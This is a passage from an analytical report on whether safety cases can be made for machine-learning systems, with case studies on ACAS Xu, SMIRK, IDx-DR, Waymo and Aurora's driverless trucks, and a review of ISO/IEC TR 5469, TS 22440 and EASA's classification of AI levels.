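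The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table, which takes more than 2 GB of memory (*Reluplex*, 2017). An array of 45 small neural networks approximates the table. According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) puts the size of the model at about 13,000 parameters, which is very small by modern standards.

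With five such inputs, an engineer can describe a dangerous situation as five ranges and state what the network must advise there. A pilot can understand these ranges, and a set of them could cover the whole operating domain. The proof still assumes that the inputs are correct. If the sensors report the other aircraft in the wrong place, the network may give advice that is right for the reported position but not for the actual one.

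A camera image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and nobody can write down ranges that include every picture of a pedestrian and nothing else. Tools usually start from one image and prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, ε. A proof for one photograph of a standing person doesn't cover the next photograph, or one of someone crouching. Increasing ε doesn't solve this, because changes large enough to turn a standing person into a crouching one could also erase the person.

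Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The competition's 25 sets of problems included ACAS Xu, networks that classify small photographs, and VGG16, a much larger image network. One team also offered a method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. A safety case that relies on a proof from one of these tools also needs a reason to trust the tool.

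The limit on network size may rise as tools improve, but faster tools won't make up for the lack of a mathematical definition of a pedestrian. So in an early assessment of an application, whether engineers can state the dangerous situations as ranges of inputs is more informative than how big the network will be.

### Does anyone have to trust the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems, prefer to build systems that need little trust in the model. Their "dependability" view requires people to understand a critical component almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning, so the safety case should rest on simpler parts that guard the model. Under the alternative "trustworthy" view, developers try to assure the model itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they summarise the choice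 as one between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI".

Using a guard to limit what the model can do works best when the guard needs little perception. Examples include a geofence, which uses the vehicle's position to keep it inside a permitted area, and a shuttle on a dedicated track. Conventional software can enforce such limits however badly the model performs.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the main objections to such guards. The guards are crude. A geofence can keep a drone over a field, but it won't stop the drone from hitting a farmer standing there. A more discriminating guard has to perceive the farmer, which normally takes machine learning. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that an autonomous vehicle calculates its behaviour from a model of the world that its perception system builds. In the dependability view, nobody can assure the accuracy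 of that model. If the model omits a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same model will let the vehicle drive on.

They suggest reducing the trust placed in perception by using different kinds of sensors, several layers of defence and very small operating domains. But an argument based on different sensors needs some claim about shared failures, and they hold that independence can't be validated. Taken strictly, their position leaves few options for a vehicle that moves freely among people.

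It seems too strict as a general verdict because it gives too little weight to the reliability target. A team can show that a network fails less than once in 1,000 demands by running 3,000 representative tests, without understanding the network completely. BMW's framework uses this. In the published example, all three channels contain neural networks, but each needs only modest reliability, and a simple voter combines their outputs. The safety argument also doesn't rely on the function that drives the car smoothly, because the emergency channels brake if that function doesn't respond strongly enough. The car won regulatory approval, which shows that a safety case can succeed without complete understanding of every network, though it doesn't prove that the channels fail independently.

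The dependability view is much more convincing as advice on design. A developer who needs no more than one failure in a billion hours should rely on parts that people can analyse to meet that target, and give the model a job in which its errors matter less.

### Three questions to ask before building

A team can judge roughly from a sketch of the design whether the system has a safe state, how fast it must reach that state, and whether a simple check can detect a bad output.

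The warehouse vehicle can stop if a monitor finds that its network has missed a person. The network should detect a person six metres away, and the vehicle needs two metres to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, the remaining four metres give the monitor about 2.7 seconds, or 80 images at 30 images a second, to find the missed detection. By comparison, a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in one second.

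Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Conventional software can confirm that a planned route crosses no walls on the map, even if it couldn't have found the route. But confirming the output "there is nobody in this image" takes another detector.

The following table gives rough answers for five designs:

| Design | Safe state | Time to reach it | Simple check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vehicle at 1.5 m/s | Stop | Seconds | A scanner detects any nearby obstacle |
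| Car in a motorway jam | Stop in the lane | Seconds | Separate sensors measure the distance ahead |
| Car changing lanes at 130 km/h | Return to the old lane, if it is still free | Perhaps a second | Difficult, because it must predict what other drivers will do |
| Fixed-wing drone avoiding a collision | No standstill, so it must keep manoeuvring | Seconds | Software can project both flight paths, if the positions are correct |
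| Model that reads medical scans | Pass the scan to a specialist | Minutes to days | None for a missed tumour |

The scan reader has the easiest fallback in the table, but nothing triggers it when the model misses a tumour, because the output is the same as for a healthy scan. The hospital could have specialists read every scan and use the model only to set the order. A tumour the model missed would then be diagnosed later, and the safety case would have to show how long a patient can safely wait.

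## What happened when safety cases were attempted for easy and hard applications?

Developers have published only a few attempts at safety cases for machine-learning systems. The systems range from a function that analyses the sound of a car's tyres to self-driving trucks on a Texas highway.

### Listening for a wet road

The chassis-control function is the simplest of them. Microphones in the wheel housings pick up tyre noise, from which a learned classifier detects whether the road is dry. The car then adapts components such as its suspension or spoiler.

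The prospects for a safety case were good from the start because the classifier has only two possible answers and only one kind of mistake is dangerous. If it reports a wet road when the road is dry, the car just drives more cautiously than necessary, so the classifier can answer "not dry" whenever it is unsure. Burton and colleagues, who included engineers from Porsche, also had experience with an earlier version of the function.

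In that earlier version, the chassis control strictly limited what the classifier could influence, and the classifier needed only normal quality management. The developers then considered loosening the limits to get more benefit from the classifier. This raised the requirement to ASIL B, the second-lowest of four safety integrity levels for cars, although the classifier's task and the roads were the same.

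The requirement is simply that the classifier must not report "dry" on a road that isn't. The team traced possible errors to the tyres, the road surface and the medium the sound travels through, and broke each down into properties such as tyre pressure and rubber mixture. Even for this simple function, there were too many combinations to test. Ten properties with five values each would give almost ten million. Experts cut the number by judging which properties could affect each other. For tyre dimensions, they tested only the smallest and largest values.

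The model made these shortcuts easier to defend. Training produces a prototype, a typical sound pattern for a dry road. In operation, the classifier measures how far the current sound is from the prototype and outputs "dry" only if the distance is small. A fitted curve adjusts the prototype to the circumstances. Engineers could examine the prototype and judge whether it matched the sound of a dry road. They also found no region where a small change in the sound caused a sudden jump in the output, which let them drop many field tests.

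The team also found that the classifier performs poorly on completely new types of road surface, and that the curve sometimes shifts the prototype towards the sound of wet roads, which makes the dangerous error more likely. They proposed runtime monitoring for such cases.

The biggest gap is statistical, because Burton and colleagues publish no error rate and don't settle what rate a team should have to show or when it may stop testing. Their argument is mostly qualitative, with field tests to check its assumptions. They call it convincing but recommend that a qualified outsider examine it. The result fits the favourable outlook, but so far only by their own judgment.

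### A pedestrian detector in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took on the harder task of making a complete safety case for a deep neural network that recognises pedestrians. The network is part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built, and they published the software along with the safety case.

SMIRK brakes only in a simulator, and its operating domain is deliberately minimal. Its developers can know the environment completely, because a simulated street contains only what somebody has put there. Burton and Herd's classification would place SMIRK among the opaque systems with a simple, well-defined task, for which a convincing safety case might be possible. The forecast for a safety case would have been poor on a real street, because nobody can fully define a pedestrian or interpret the network.

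Borg and colleagues followed all six stages of AMLAS, the York procedure. As far as they know, nobody outside the group that wrote AMLAS had applied it so comprehensively. They tested the complete braking system as well as the network, because testing a model on images alone misses many safety violations. They also added a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. They concluded that the evidence for the network was sufficient.

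The safety case has 34 pieces of evidence, and Borg and colleagues stress how large it became even for such a small domain. A team that intends to use AMLAS on a real road should expect to need at least as much evidence.

One of their lessons also reveals a weak point, which is that a simulator particularly limits the value of negative examples, the ones that teach a detector what is not a pedestrian. This is because a real street has statues, posters and people-shaped shadows that no developer thought to model. A detector that never causes false braking in simulation may often cause it on real streets.

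The other lesson is that weighting the errors in the score used to choose between trained models is a safety decision. Suppose one model misses 1% of pedestrians and brakes needlessly in 3% of encounters with no pedestrian, while another misses 2% and brakes needlessly in 0.5%. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the first model has the lower penalty, 13 points against 20.5. If they count equally, the second has the lower penalty, 2.5 points against 4. Borg and colleagues advise the whole project team to agree on the weights.

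SMIRK is good evidence that an independent team can complete the AMLAS procedure. But it provides little evidence about whether a pedestrian detector can be assured for public roads, because the simulator removed the part of the problem that makes a safety case unlikely to succeed.

### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

In medicine, a developer usually has to convince a regulator with a clinical trial. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to screen for a disease without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

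Much about this application was promising beforehand. The patient sits still indoors in front of a specified camera, specialists have an established scale for grading the disease, and clinics had collected many photographs. If a photograph is too poor to read, the clinic can refer the patient. A missed case is harder to catch, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's test gives another chance to find it.

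The target was also modest. The trial required the device to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 82.5% of other patients (specificity). The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites, and 819 could be included in the analysis. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

The device therefore missed about one in eight patients who had the disease. The warehouse vehicle could never operate with such a miss rate, but a screening device can if many patients would otherwise go unexamined. The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not rule out a true value below 85%. The device would have failed if a stricter regulator had required the whole interval to lie above the target.

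IDx-DR supports the idea that a narrow task, a controlled setting and a tolerable error rate make assurance easier, but its success also depended on the regulator's willingness to accept that error rate.

### Waymo's taxis

Driving on city streets looked like a hard application because the environment is open, the perception networks are opaque and a mistake can kill. Somebody who applied the usual criteria in 2018 would probably have predicted that a safety case would fail, at least for a service without a human driver.

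Waymo nevertheless opened such a service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. In 2023 it published the structure of its safety case for the claim that the service poses no unreasonable risk. The case covers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software, its driving behavior, and the daily running of the service. Waymo also assesses how credible the evidence for each claim is, but most of that evidence is not public.

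The crash record can be examined in more detail. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. They had 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the difference is too large for small flaws in the benchmark to explain.

The record is weaker for deaths alone. Human drivers would average 1.4 fatal events over 127 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 25% chance of having none.

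In December 2025 Waymo also recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A school bus with its lights flashing is an easy situation to foresee, but the cars still mishandled it after more than 100 million miles.

Most of the crash evidence came after the cars were on the road. A forecaster in 2018 would have needed to predict that Waymo could start in a few suitable areas, that regulators would let it, and that it could afford to expand slowly, and could not have inferred any of this from the complexity of city traffic.

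### What Aurora argued

In *Progress toward commercializing self-driving technology* (2021), Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, planned to launch a trucking service by late 2023 and driverless ride-hailing in 2024. This order is a rough ranking of the two applications. Waymo ranked them the other way round in practice, and in 2023 it put its trucks aside to concentrate on taxis. Commercial reasons influenced both companies, so neither ranking is based on assurability alone.

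One could argue that automated highway trucking is an easy application or a hard one. A highway has few pedestrians, and a single route between two cities is a small operating domain. But a loaded truck at highway speed needs a long distance to stop, and stopping in its lane is dangerous.

Aurora chose the highway between Dallas and Houston. In its safety case, Aurora argues that the truck drives well when everything works, fails safely, and copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Aurora also argues that it corrects safety problems and is trustworthy as a company.

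Aurora turned events from its road tests into simulations and varied them to cover rare situations, according to its *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023). It also simulated collisions that its trucks had never encountered, based on a US government list of the ways vehicles crash.

Aurora looked at 32 fatal collisions involving tractor-trailers on the route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision. Aurora simulated those 29 and concluded that its system would have prevented all of them.

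The result is relevant, but the sample consists of accidents that human drivers caused, and a computer that never gets tired or drunk should do well on those. The exercise can't show which accidents only a computer would cause, such as a crash caused by braking hard for a reflection, because records of human driving don't include them.

By launch, Aurora's trucks had driven about three million commercial miles, nearly all with a human operator on board. If none of these miles involved a death, the 3/p rule gives an upper bound of one fatal event per million miles, about 90 times the human rate. The part of the safety case that covers fatal accidents therefore has to rest mainly on simulation and engineering analysis. *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025), by Aurora's chief executive, cites nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests as evidence.

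### Aurora's forecasts

Aurora also published a figure for its progress, the Autonomy Readiness Measure. This is the weighted share of the safety case's claims that the company has completed. Together with the launch dates, it allows a comparison that is rare in this field:

| When Aurora gave the date | Readiness reported | Forecast launch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | Late 2023 | About 16 months too early |
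| August 2022 | – | Late 2024 | About 4 months too early |
| August 2023 | 65% | End of 2024 | About 4 months too early |
| February 2024 | 93% | End of 2024 | About 4 months too early |
| July 2024 | – | End of 2024 | About 4 months too early |
| October 2024 | 97% | April 2025 | Correct |
| February 2025 | 99% | April 2025 | Correct |

The trucks began regular driverless runs on April 27, 2025, after readiness reached 100%, as reported in Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

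Aurora's first forecast was poor. When Aurora replaced it, the company blamed supply chains and told shareholders that its key technical work was on schedule, according to WITF's *Pennsylvania-based Aurora delays launch of self-driving trucking citing supply shortages* (2022). The second forecast was only about four months off after more than two years, which is good by the standards of large engineering projects.

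However, Aurora did much worse on a second milestone. In August 2023, it expected its driving system to be "Aurora Driver Ready" by the end of that year, meaning that validation would be complete and the driving system's part of the safety case closed. The remaining year was for the truck itself.

The system was not ready by then. Aurora merged the milestone with the launch planned for the end of 2024, which its *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024) described as the best use of resources. Aurora closed the last software claims only in April 2025, about 16 months after the original date. The launch slipped by only four months because the plan had a year of slack between the two milestones. The launch dates alone therefore make Aurora look much better at predicting its software's safety case than it was.

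### Why 93% was not nearly finished

Readiness rose from 44% in the first quarter of 2023 to 65% in the second and 84% in the third. Reaching 100% took 16 months longer than a linear extrapolation of those figures would have predicted (around mid-December 2023).

Readiness rose by 49 points in the nine and a half months to mid-January 2024. The last seven points took about 15 months, so monthly progress fell to roughly an eleventh of its earlier rate.

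Aurora's *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) lists the work that remained at 97% completion: parts of the surface streets, some rarer kinds of roadworks, and a few claims about redundant systems in the truck. Aurora had scheduled some of this work late. Rare roadworks are also slow to validate because trucks seldom encounter them.

Aurora originally estimated that the driving system would be ready at about 95%, with the last 5% for the truck. But Aurora was still validating the driving software at 97%, and its *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) attributes the rise to 99% to software claims. The weights therefore did not separate work on the driving system from work on the truck as intended, and they poorly predicted how long each claim would take.

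The percentage of claims completed also doesn't show whether the rest can be completed. If a claim with a weight of 1% is impossible to support, the measure can reach 99% but the truck can never launch. A forecaster would learn more from a list of the open claims, the evidence each one still needs, and a reason to expect that the team can get it.

At least in Aurora's project, average performance was easier to forecast than the completion of a safety argument. The share of loads that needed no on-site help was 75% in the second quarter of 2024, when Aurora's *Second Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) predicted about 90% at launch. The software released for the launch achieved 95%, and the average across all software versions was 88%. Performance could also change quickly. A software problem during two weeks of autumn 2024 lowered the quarterly figure from 88% to 79%.

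The company had already written a safety case for a much easier application. For a television series that appeared in May 2023, it drove former president Barack Obama around its Pittsburgh test site in a car with no safety driver, and it tailored a safety case to that ride. It closed the highway case almost two years after the broadcast. One trip on a closed site involves far less exposure than a freight service, so the gap doesn't reflect the difference in environment alone. But comparisons with the same company and basic technology are rare, and in this one the easier application came first, as the criteria would predict.

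### A closed case and a person in the driver's seat

Aurora's launch of driverless trucks covered one route, in daytime and clear weather, with two types of trailer. Less than three weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat (Axios, *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*, 2025).

The truck manufacturer PACCAR had requested the observer because its vehicle contained certain prototype parts. Urmson wrote that the observer would not drive and that the safety case showed the observer was unnecessary, but Aurora agreed to the request. Although Aurora's readiness measure was at 100%, PACCAR, an important partner, was not willing to rely on the result.

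This makes it harder to score the forecasts. The launch date was April 2025 if "launch" means that the computer does all the driving, but later if it means a lasting service with nobody behind the wheel. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) announced plans for a new fleet without the requested observer in the second quarter of 2026, and FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported its launch on July 23. By that stricter definition, the forecast of a late-2023 launch was about two and a half years too early.

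The usual criteria would miss this obstacle, because a forecaster who examined the highway, the training data and the neural networks would not have learned about prototype parts in the base vehicle. A federal rule was another problem. It requires the driver of a stopped truck to place warning devices behind it within ten minutes. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead, waited two years, was refused in December 2024, and launched with a workaround.

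Aurora's forecasts for the expansion were only partly accurate. Before the launch, it expected to have "tens of trucks" by the end of 2025. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports ten driverless trucks in December and a temporary reduction soon afterwards. The company planned to validate driving in rain in the second half of 2025 but later expected to finish in January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. It opened the route to El Paso as planned. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Aurora (2026) said it was positioned to put hundreds of driverless trucks on the road that year.

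Aurora made these forecasts while it was raising money from investors, $853 million in 2023 and $483 million in 2024. Its need for investment gave it a reason to be optimistic, although repeated delays would also have damaged its credibility. An independent forecaster might have been more or less accurate.

### Missing failures and hindsight

All five attempts ended in something their developers could call a success, so someone could have predicted every outcome correctly by always predicting success, without knowing anything about the applications. The results therefore can't show that the proposed criteria distinguish applications that will succeed from those that will fail.

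Some attempts fail, but developers have little reason to publish their failures. Aurora told shareholders in August 2023 that its competitive field had "thinned dramatically". When a company gives up, outsiders seldom learn whether it ran out of money, couldn't make its trucks drive well, or had a good system but no way to show it was safe. Only the last is a failure of assurance, and it would be the most useful to study.

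Deployment is also weak evidence that a safety case was sound. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over, which was its fallback. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. Until then, anyone judging by deployment alone would have counted Cruise as a success alongside Waymo.

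Hindsight distorts the easy cases too. The chassis-control function can accurately be described as having two possible answers and a safe default, which makes its success look obvious now, or as a learned model that affects the stability of a fast car and has to cope with every tyre and road surface. Anyone who knows the outcome will tend to pick the description that fits it, so forecasters should have to write down both their description and their prediction beforehand.

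Nobody appears to have published a study that predicted whether safety cases could be made for a range of machine-learning applications and then compared the predictions with what happened. Aurora's record comes closest, but Aurora predicted when its safety case would be finished and never published a probability that the case would fail.

A proper test would need a list of planned applications, each with a safety target, a deadline and a named reviewer whose acceptance would count as success. Several people would score the applications independently, and somebody would have to follow the abandoned projects as closely as the successful ones. With 20 applications, coin tosses would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But if 16 of the 20 failed, someone who always predicted failure would get 16 right, so the forecasters would also have to get more than 16 right.

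## How do standards and regulators already sort machine-learning applications?

Standards bodies and regulators already sort machine-learning applications to decide which rules a new product must meet. The closest thing to an official scale of assurability is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

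TR 5469 deals with functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. One such system is a light barrier that shuts down a press when someone reaches in. The basic standard in this field, IEC 61508, assumes conventional software, and some other standards forbid AI outright. TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements, and it presents its classification scheme only as "an example".

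The scheme has two axes. One is the technology class:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards don't fully cover the technology, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
- **Class III:** existing standards don't cover the technology, and no known methods give it the properties it needs.

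Parts of the same system can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network are in Class I because engineers can review them like any other code. The trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

The other axis is the usage level, which depends on how closely the AI is connected to the safety function. The examples in this table apply the definitions to the warehouse vehicle:

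| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network detects people and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model reports that a brake sensor is wearing out |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the braking software |
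| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write a display of brake wear |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner avoids busy aisles, so the vehicle brakes for people less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept apart from it | A model on a separate computer forecasts orders |

The class and the usage level together determine what a developer can do:

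| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing concepts plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

Existing standards are enough for eight of the 18 combinations, five need extra requirements, and five have no known solution. This ranking is very coarse. All five Class II combinations from A1 to C have the same entry, "appropriate set of requirements", and developers have to work out what is appropriate from later chapters. The table allows a model to keep learning in operation only at Level D.

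### A warehouse vehicle and a hydrogen leak

In the original warehouse design, the network triggers the brakes, so its usage level is A1. It can't be in Class I, because IEC 61508 doesn't cover a function learned from examples. Engineers could disagree about whether it belongs in Class II or Class III. One might choose Class II because the hall is closed, the speed is low and the target needs only 3,000 failure-free encounters, while another might choose Class III out of concern for people lying on the floor.

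Choosing the class requires knowing whether additional methods can reduce the risk enough. Anyone who knew that would already have predicted most of what matters about the safety case, so the class records a forecast but gives little help in making one.

The usage level is much easier to determine before building, because a sketch of the design is enough. It also changes with the design. If a laser scanner with conventional software stops the vehicle, and the network is used only to slow it down early when people are ahead, the network's usage level changes from A1 to C.

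The boundary between C and D can still cause trouble. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a warning system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. One model estimates how fast hydrogen is leaking, and another forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can act before it is concentrated enough to burn. If it reaches that concentration, an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic stops the refuelling.

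Flehmig and colleagues put the AI at Level D because the shutdown works without it, but Level C seems to fit better. They built the AI to help operators avoid the shutdown, and TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate" on a safety system (how often the system has to act).

Suppose the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. If leaks trigger it ten times a year, it fails about once a century. If operators come to rely on the forecasts, and falsely reassuring ones let more leaks grow, leaks might trigger it 20 times a year. The same system would then fail about once every 50 years.

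At Level D, existing standards are enough regardless of the technology, and the models could be updated in operation, which Flehmig and colleagues note can help in complex environments. At Level C, the team would first have to determine the class, and the models could learn only before deployment.

A Class III model at Level C gets the same verdict as a Class III model that controls the brakes by itself. This is harsh, because Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk and whose failure isn't critical. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim Level D.

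### Criticism of the scheme

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised the scheme in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* in 2022, when TR 5469 was still a draft. The article appeared in the newsletter of KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation.

One of their objections is that the usage levels ignore the risk of the whole system and its application. A slow pallet carrier and a driverless forklift that moves molten metal could both be at A1 and in Class II. Omitting the safety target is a more serious problem for a scale of assurability, and INSYTE omits it too. IEC 61508 sets safety targets, but the table doesn't combine them with the class and usage level.

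Steimers and Bömer also object that the class depends only on what functional safety standards cover, not on the features of the technology. If a committee added a good chapter on neural networks to IEC 61508, many networks could move from Class II to Class I without changing.

This objection is strongest at the boundary between Class I and Class II. Including a method in a standard may make a reviewer accept it more readily, but it doesn't make the method work better. The boundary between Class II and Class III depends on whether adequate methods exist, and any judgement of assurability has to take that into account.

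Steimers and Bömer would rather base the classes on technical features described in another chapter of the draft, such as the degree of automation, how well people can understand the system's decisions, and the complexity of the environment. A note in the published version describes such features as highly relevant to the classification, but there is no rule for turning them into a class.

The introduction to TR 5469 gives a more useful indicator, which is whether scientists understand how the inputs determine the right output. If they do, the model is likely to be transparent and fairly complete, and engineers can show that it meets functional safety requirements. This is hard to show when the phenomenon is too complex for a scientific model. For example, engineers know a good deal about how a wet road changes the sound of a tyre, but nobody has a theory that derives "pedestrian" from pixel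 values. A team can check whether such an understanding exists before collecting any data.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises how TR 5469 divides an AI system into a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses that knowledge to produce an output such as a prediction. According to TR 5469, the algorithm has no safety role of its own, so engineers can often treat it like conventional software.

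Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that helped the pilot keep control if some of the control surfaces stopped working. In this kind of system, the network is part of the controller, which sends commands to the aircraft instead of answering questions, and a wrong command can cause a crash. Anyone who treated the controller as an ordinary algorithm would miss the network, which is the part that most needs checking.

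The description in TR 5469 fits a network that has finished training, since its weights can be treated as the model and the code that runs them as the algorithm. If the network learns during flight, however, the code that changes the weights also affects how the aircraft will behave, so it does have a safety role. The classification table excludes learning in operation at every level except D, which avoids the problem but leaves developers of adaptive controllers without guidance.

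Ladkin suggests describing models by three other properties. A model is precise if the questions it answers have definite answers, accurate if its answers are correct, and traceable if it can show the reasoning behind them. A model that flags anomalies in MRI scans is not precise, because "normal" has no sharp boundary, but it can still be accurate.

A team can judge precision from the task alone and traceability largely from the type of model, but it needs tests to judge accuracy. Precision and traceability could therefore contribute to a forecast. Ladkin doesn't combine them into a ranking, and it isn't obvious how to weigh a vague but traceable model against a precise but opaque one.

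### Individual safety cases instead of fixed rules

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, doubt that fixed rules will work for machine learning. Functional safety standards usually assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL), and a table lists the measures developers should take at that level. A committee could add a similar table for neural networks, but Adler and Klaes see two obstacles.

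The standards don't state how effective the measures for conventional software have to be. Their target failure probabilities apply only to random hardware faults. Without a benchmark for software, nobody can show that a list of measures for neural networks is as effective as the list for conventional software.

The targets are also too strict for many models. A SIL 4 function may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have taken many of the usual measures. The best of these models would fail ten times as often as the most lenient SIL 4 target allows.

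They propose that developers write an assurance case, a broader term that includes safety cases, for each system. For a model learned from data, the developer would have to argue that:

1. Conventional software can hardly replace the model.
2. The rest of the system limits the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable.
3. The developer has made the failures as unlikely as reasonably practicable.
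4. The remaining failure probability meets a stated target.

A developer can draft the first two arguments from the design, before collecting data. The hard part of the forecast is whether the last argument will succeed.

The case would also expose assumptions that a checklist might hide. If a supplier's infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, the supplier has to assume that clothing doesn't block the heat. The manufacturer can then see that the camera is suitable only if the operator restricts what workers wear. After deployment, the operator can check whether such assumptions are true, which may reveal situations that nobody foresaw.

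Adler and Klaes discussed the proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers, workplace safety and standards bodies. The discussion raised several problems:

- Two auditors may judge the same case differently. Existing frameworks describe how to assess a case but not when to accept it.
- Suppliers may have to reveal trade secrets so that others can check their arguments.
- Writing and auditing the case takes expertise in both safety and data science, and very few people have both.
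- A checklist needs less reasoning, so it can be faster and cheaper.

These problems affect prediction as well as certification. With a fixed rule, even a crude one, a developer can look up the answer before building. An individual case can account for an unusual design, but the developer has to guess what an auditor will accept. More published examples would make that guess easier. Adler and Klaes recommend test areas where developers can try the approach, and public funding for the first to use it, because their work will also benefit their competitors.

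In 2022, they saw the draft of TR 5469 moving towards fixed rules. Its successor seems likely to go further in that direction.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications, is the successor to TR 5469. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. The series covers the same three situations as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

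The main change is that Part 1 of TS 22440 will contain requirements, according to DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*. Developers are meant to use it with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will give examples of application. Its committee draft was open for comments until 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

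Industry has its own reasons to want rules. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, discusses them in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He thinks that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he took the risk, but that some day he might have to explain why he didn't use AI that could have prevented an accident. He says the group is moving towards teaching AI developers functional safety management, such as tracking requirements and versions and proving that the concept is valid.

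The details of the draft may still change. In June 2026 the consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) was advertising a webinar on revisions made since the previous year. If the final text keeps the three technology classes, they will have more weight than in TR 5469. An assessor could then use Class III as grounds for rejecting a product, so disputes over the boundary between Class II and Class III would matter much more.

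### Aviation

Aviation regulators pay particular attention to the human role. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes four levels of AI:

- **Level 0:** AI collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions.
- **Level 1:** AI assists a person, for instance by suggesting a decision.
- **Level 2:** AI and people work together, and the AI can decide or act automatically under human oversight.
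- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

A developer can use the planned role of the crew or controller to determine the level before building the system. The levels are ordered by human involvement, similar to INSYTE's two scales for independence. They are only a rough guide to assurability, because a pilot may trust a Level 1 assistant too much to notice its mistakes. EASA warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough on its own.

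Criticality is a separate scale, and Soudain's *EASA Concept Paper* (March 2024) adjusts the depth of much of its guidance to it. For aircraft systems, development assurance levels run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. In the paper, EASA anticipated limits on machine learning at levels A and B until there is more experience.

Together, the two scales give only a partial order. A Level 1 assistant with low criticality should be easier to approve than a Level 2 system with high criticality. But the scales alone can't rank a Level 1 assistant with high criticality against a Level 2 system with low criticality.

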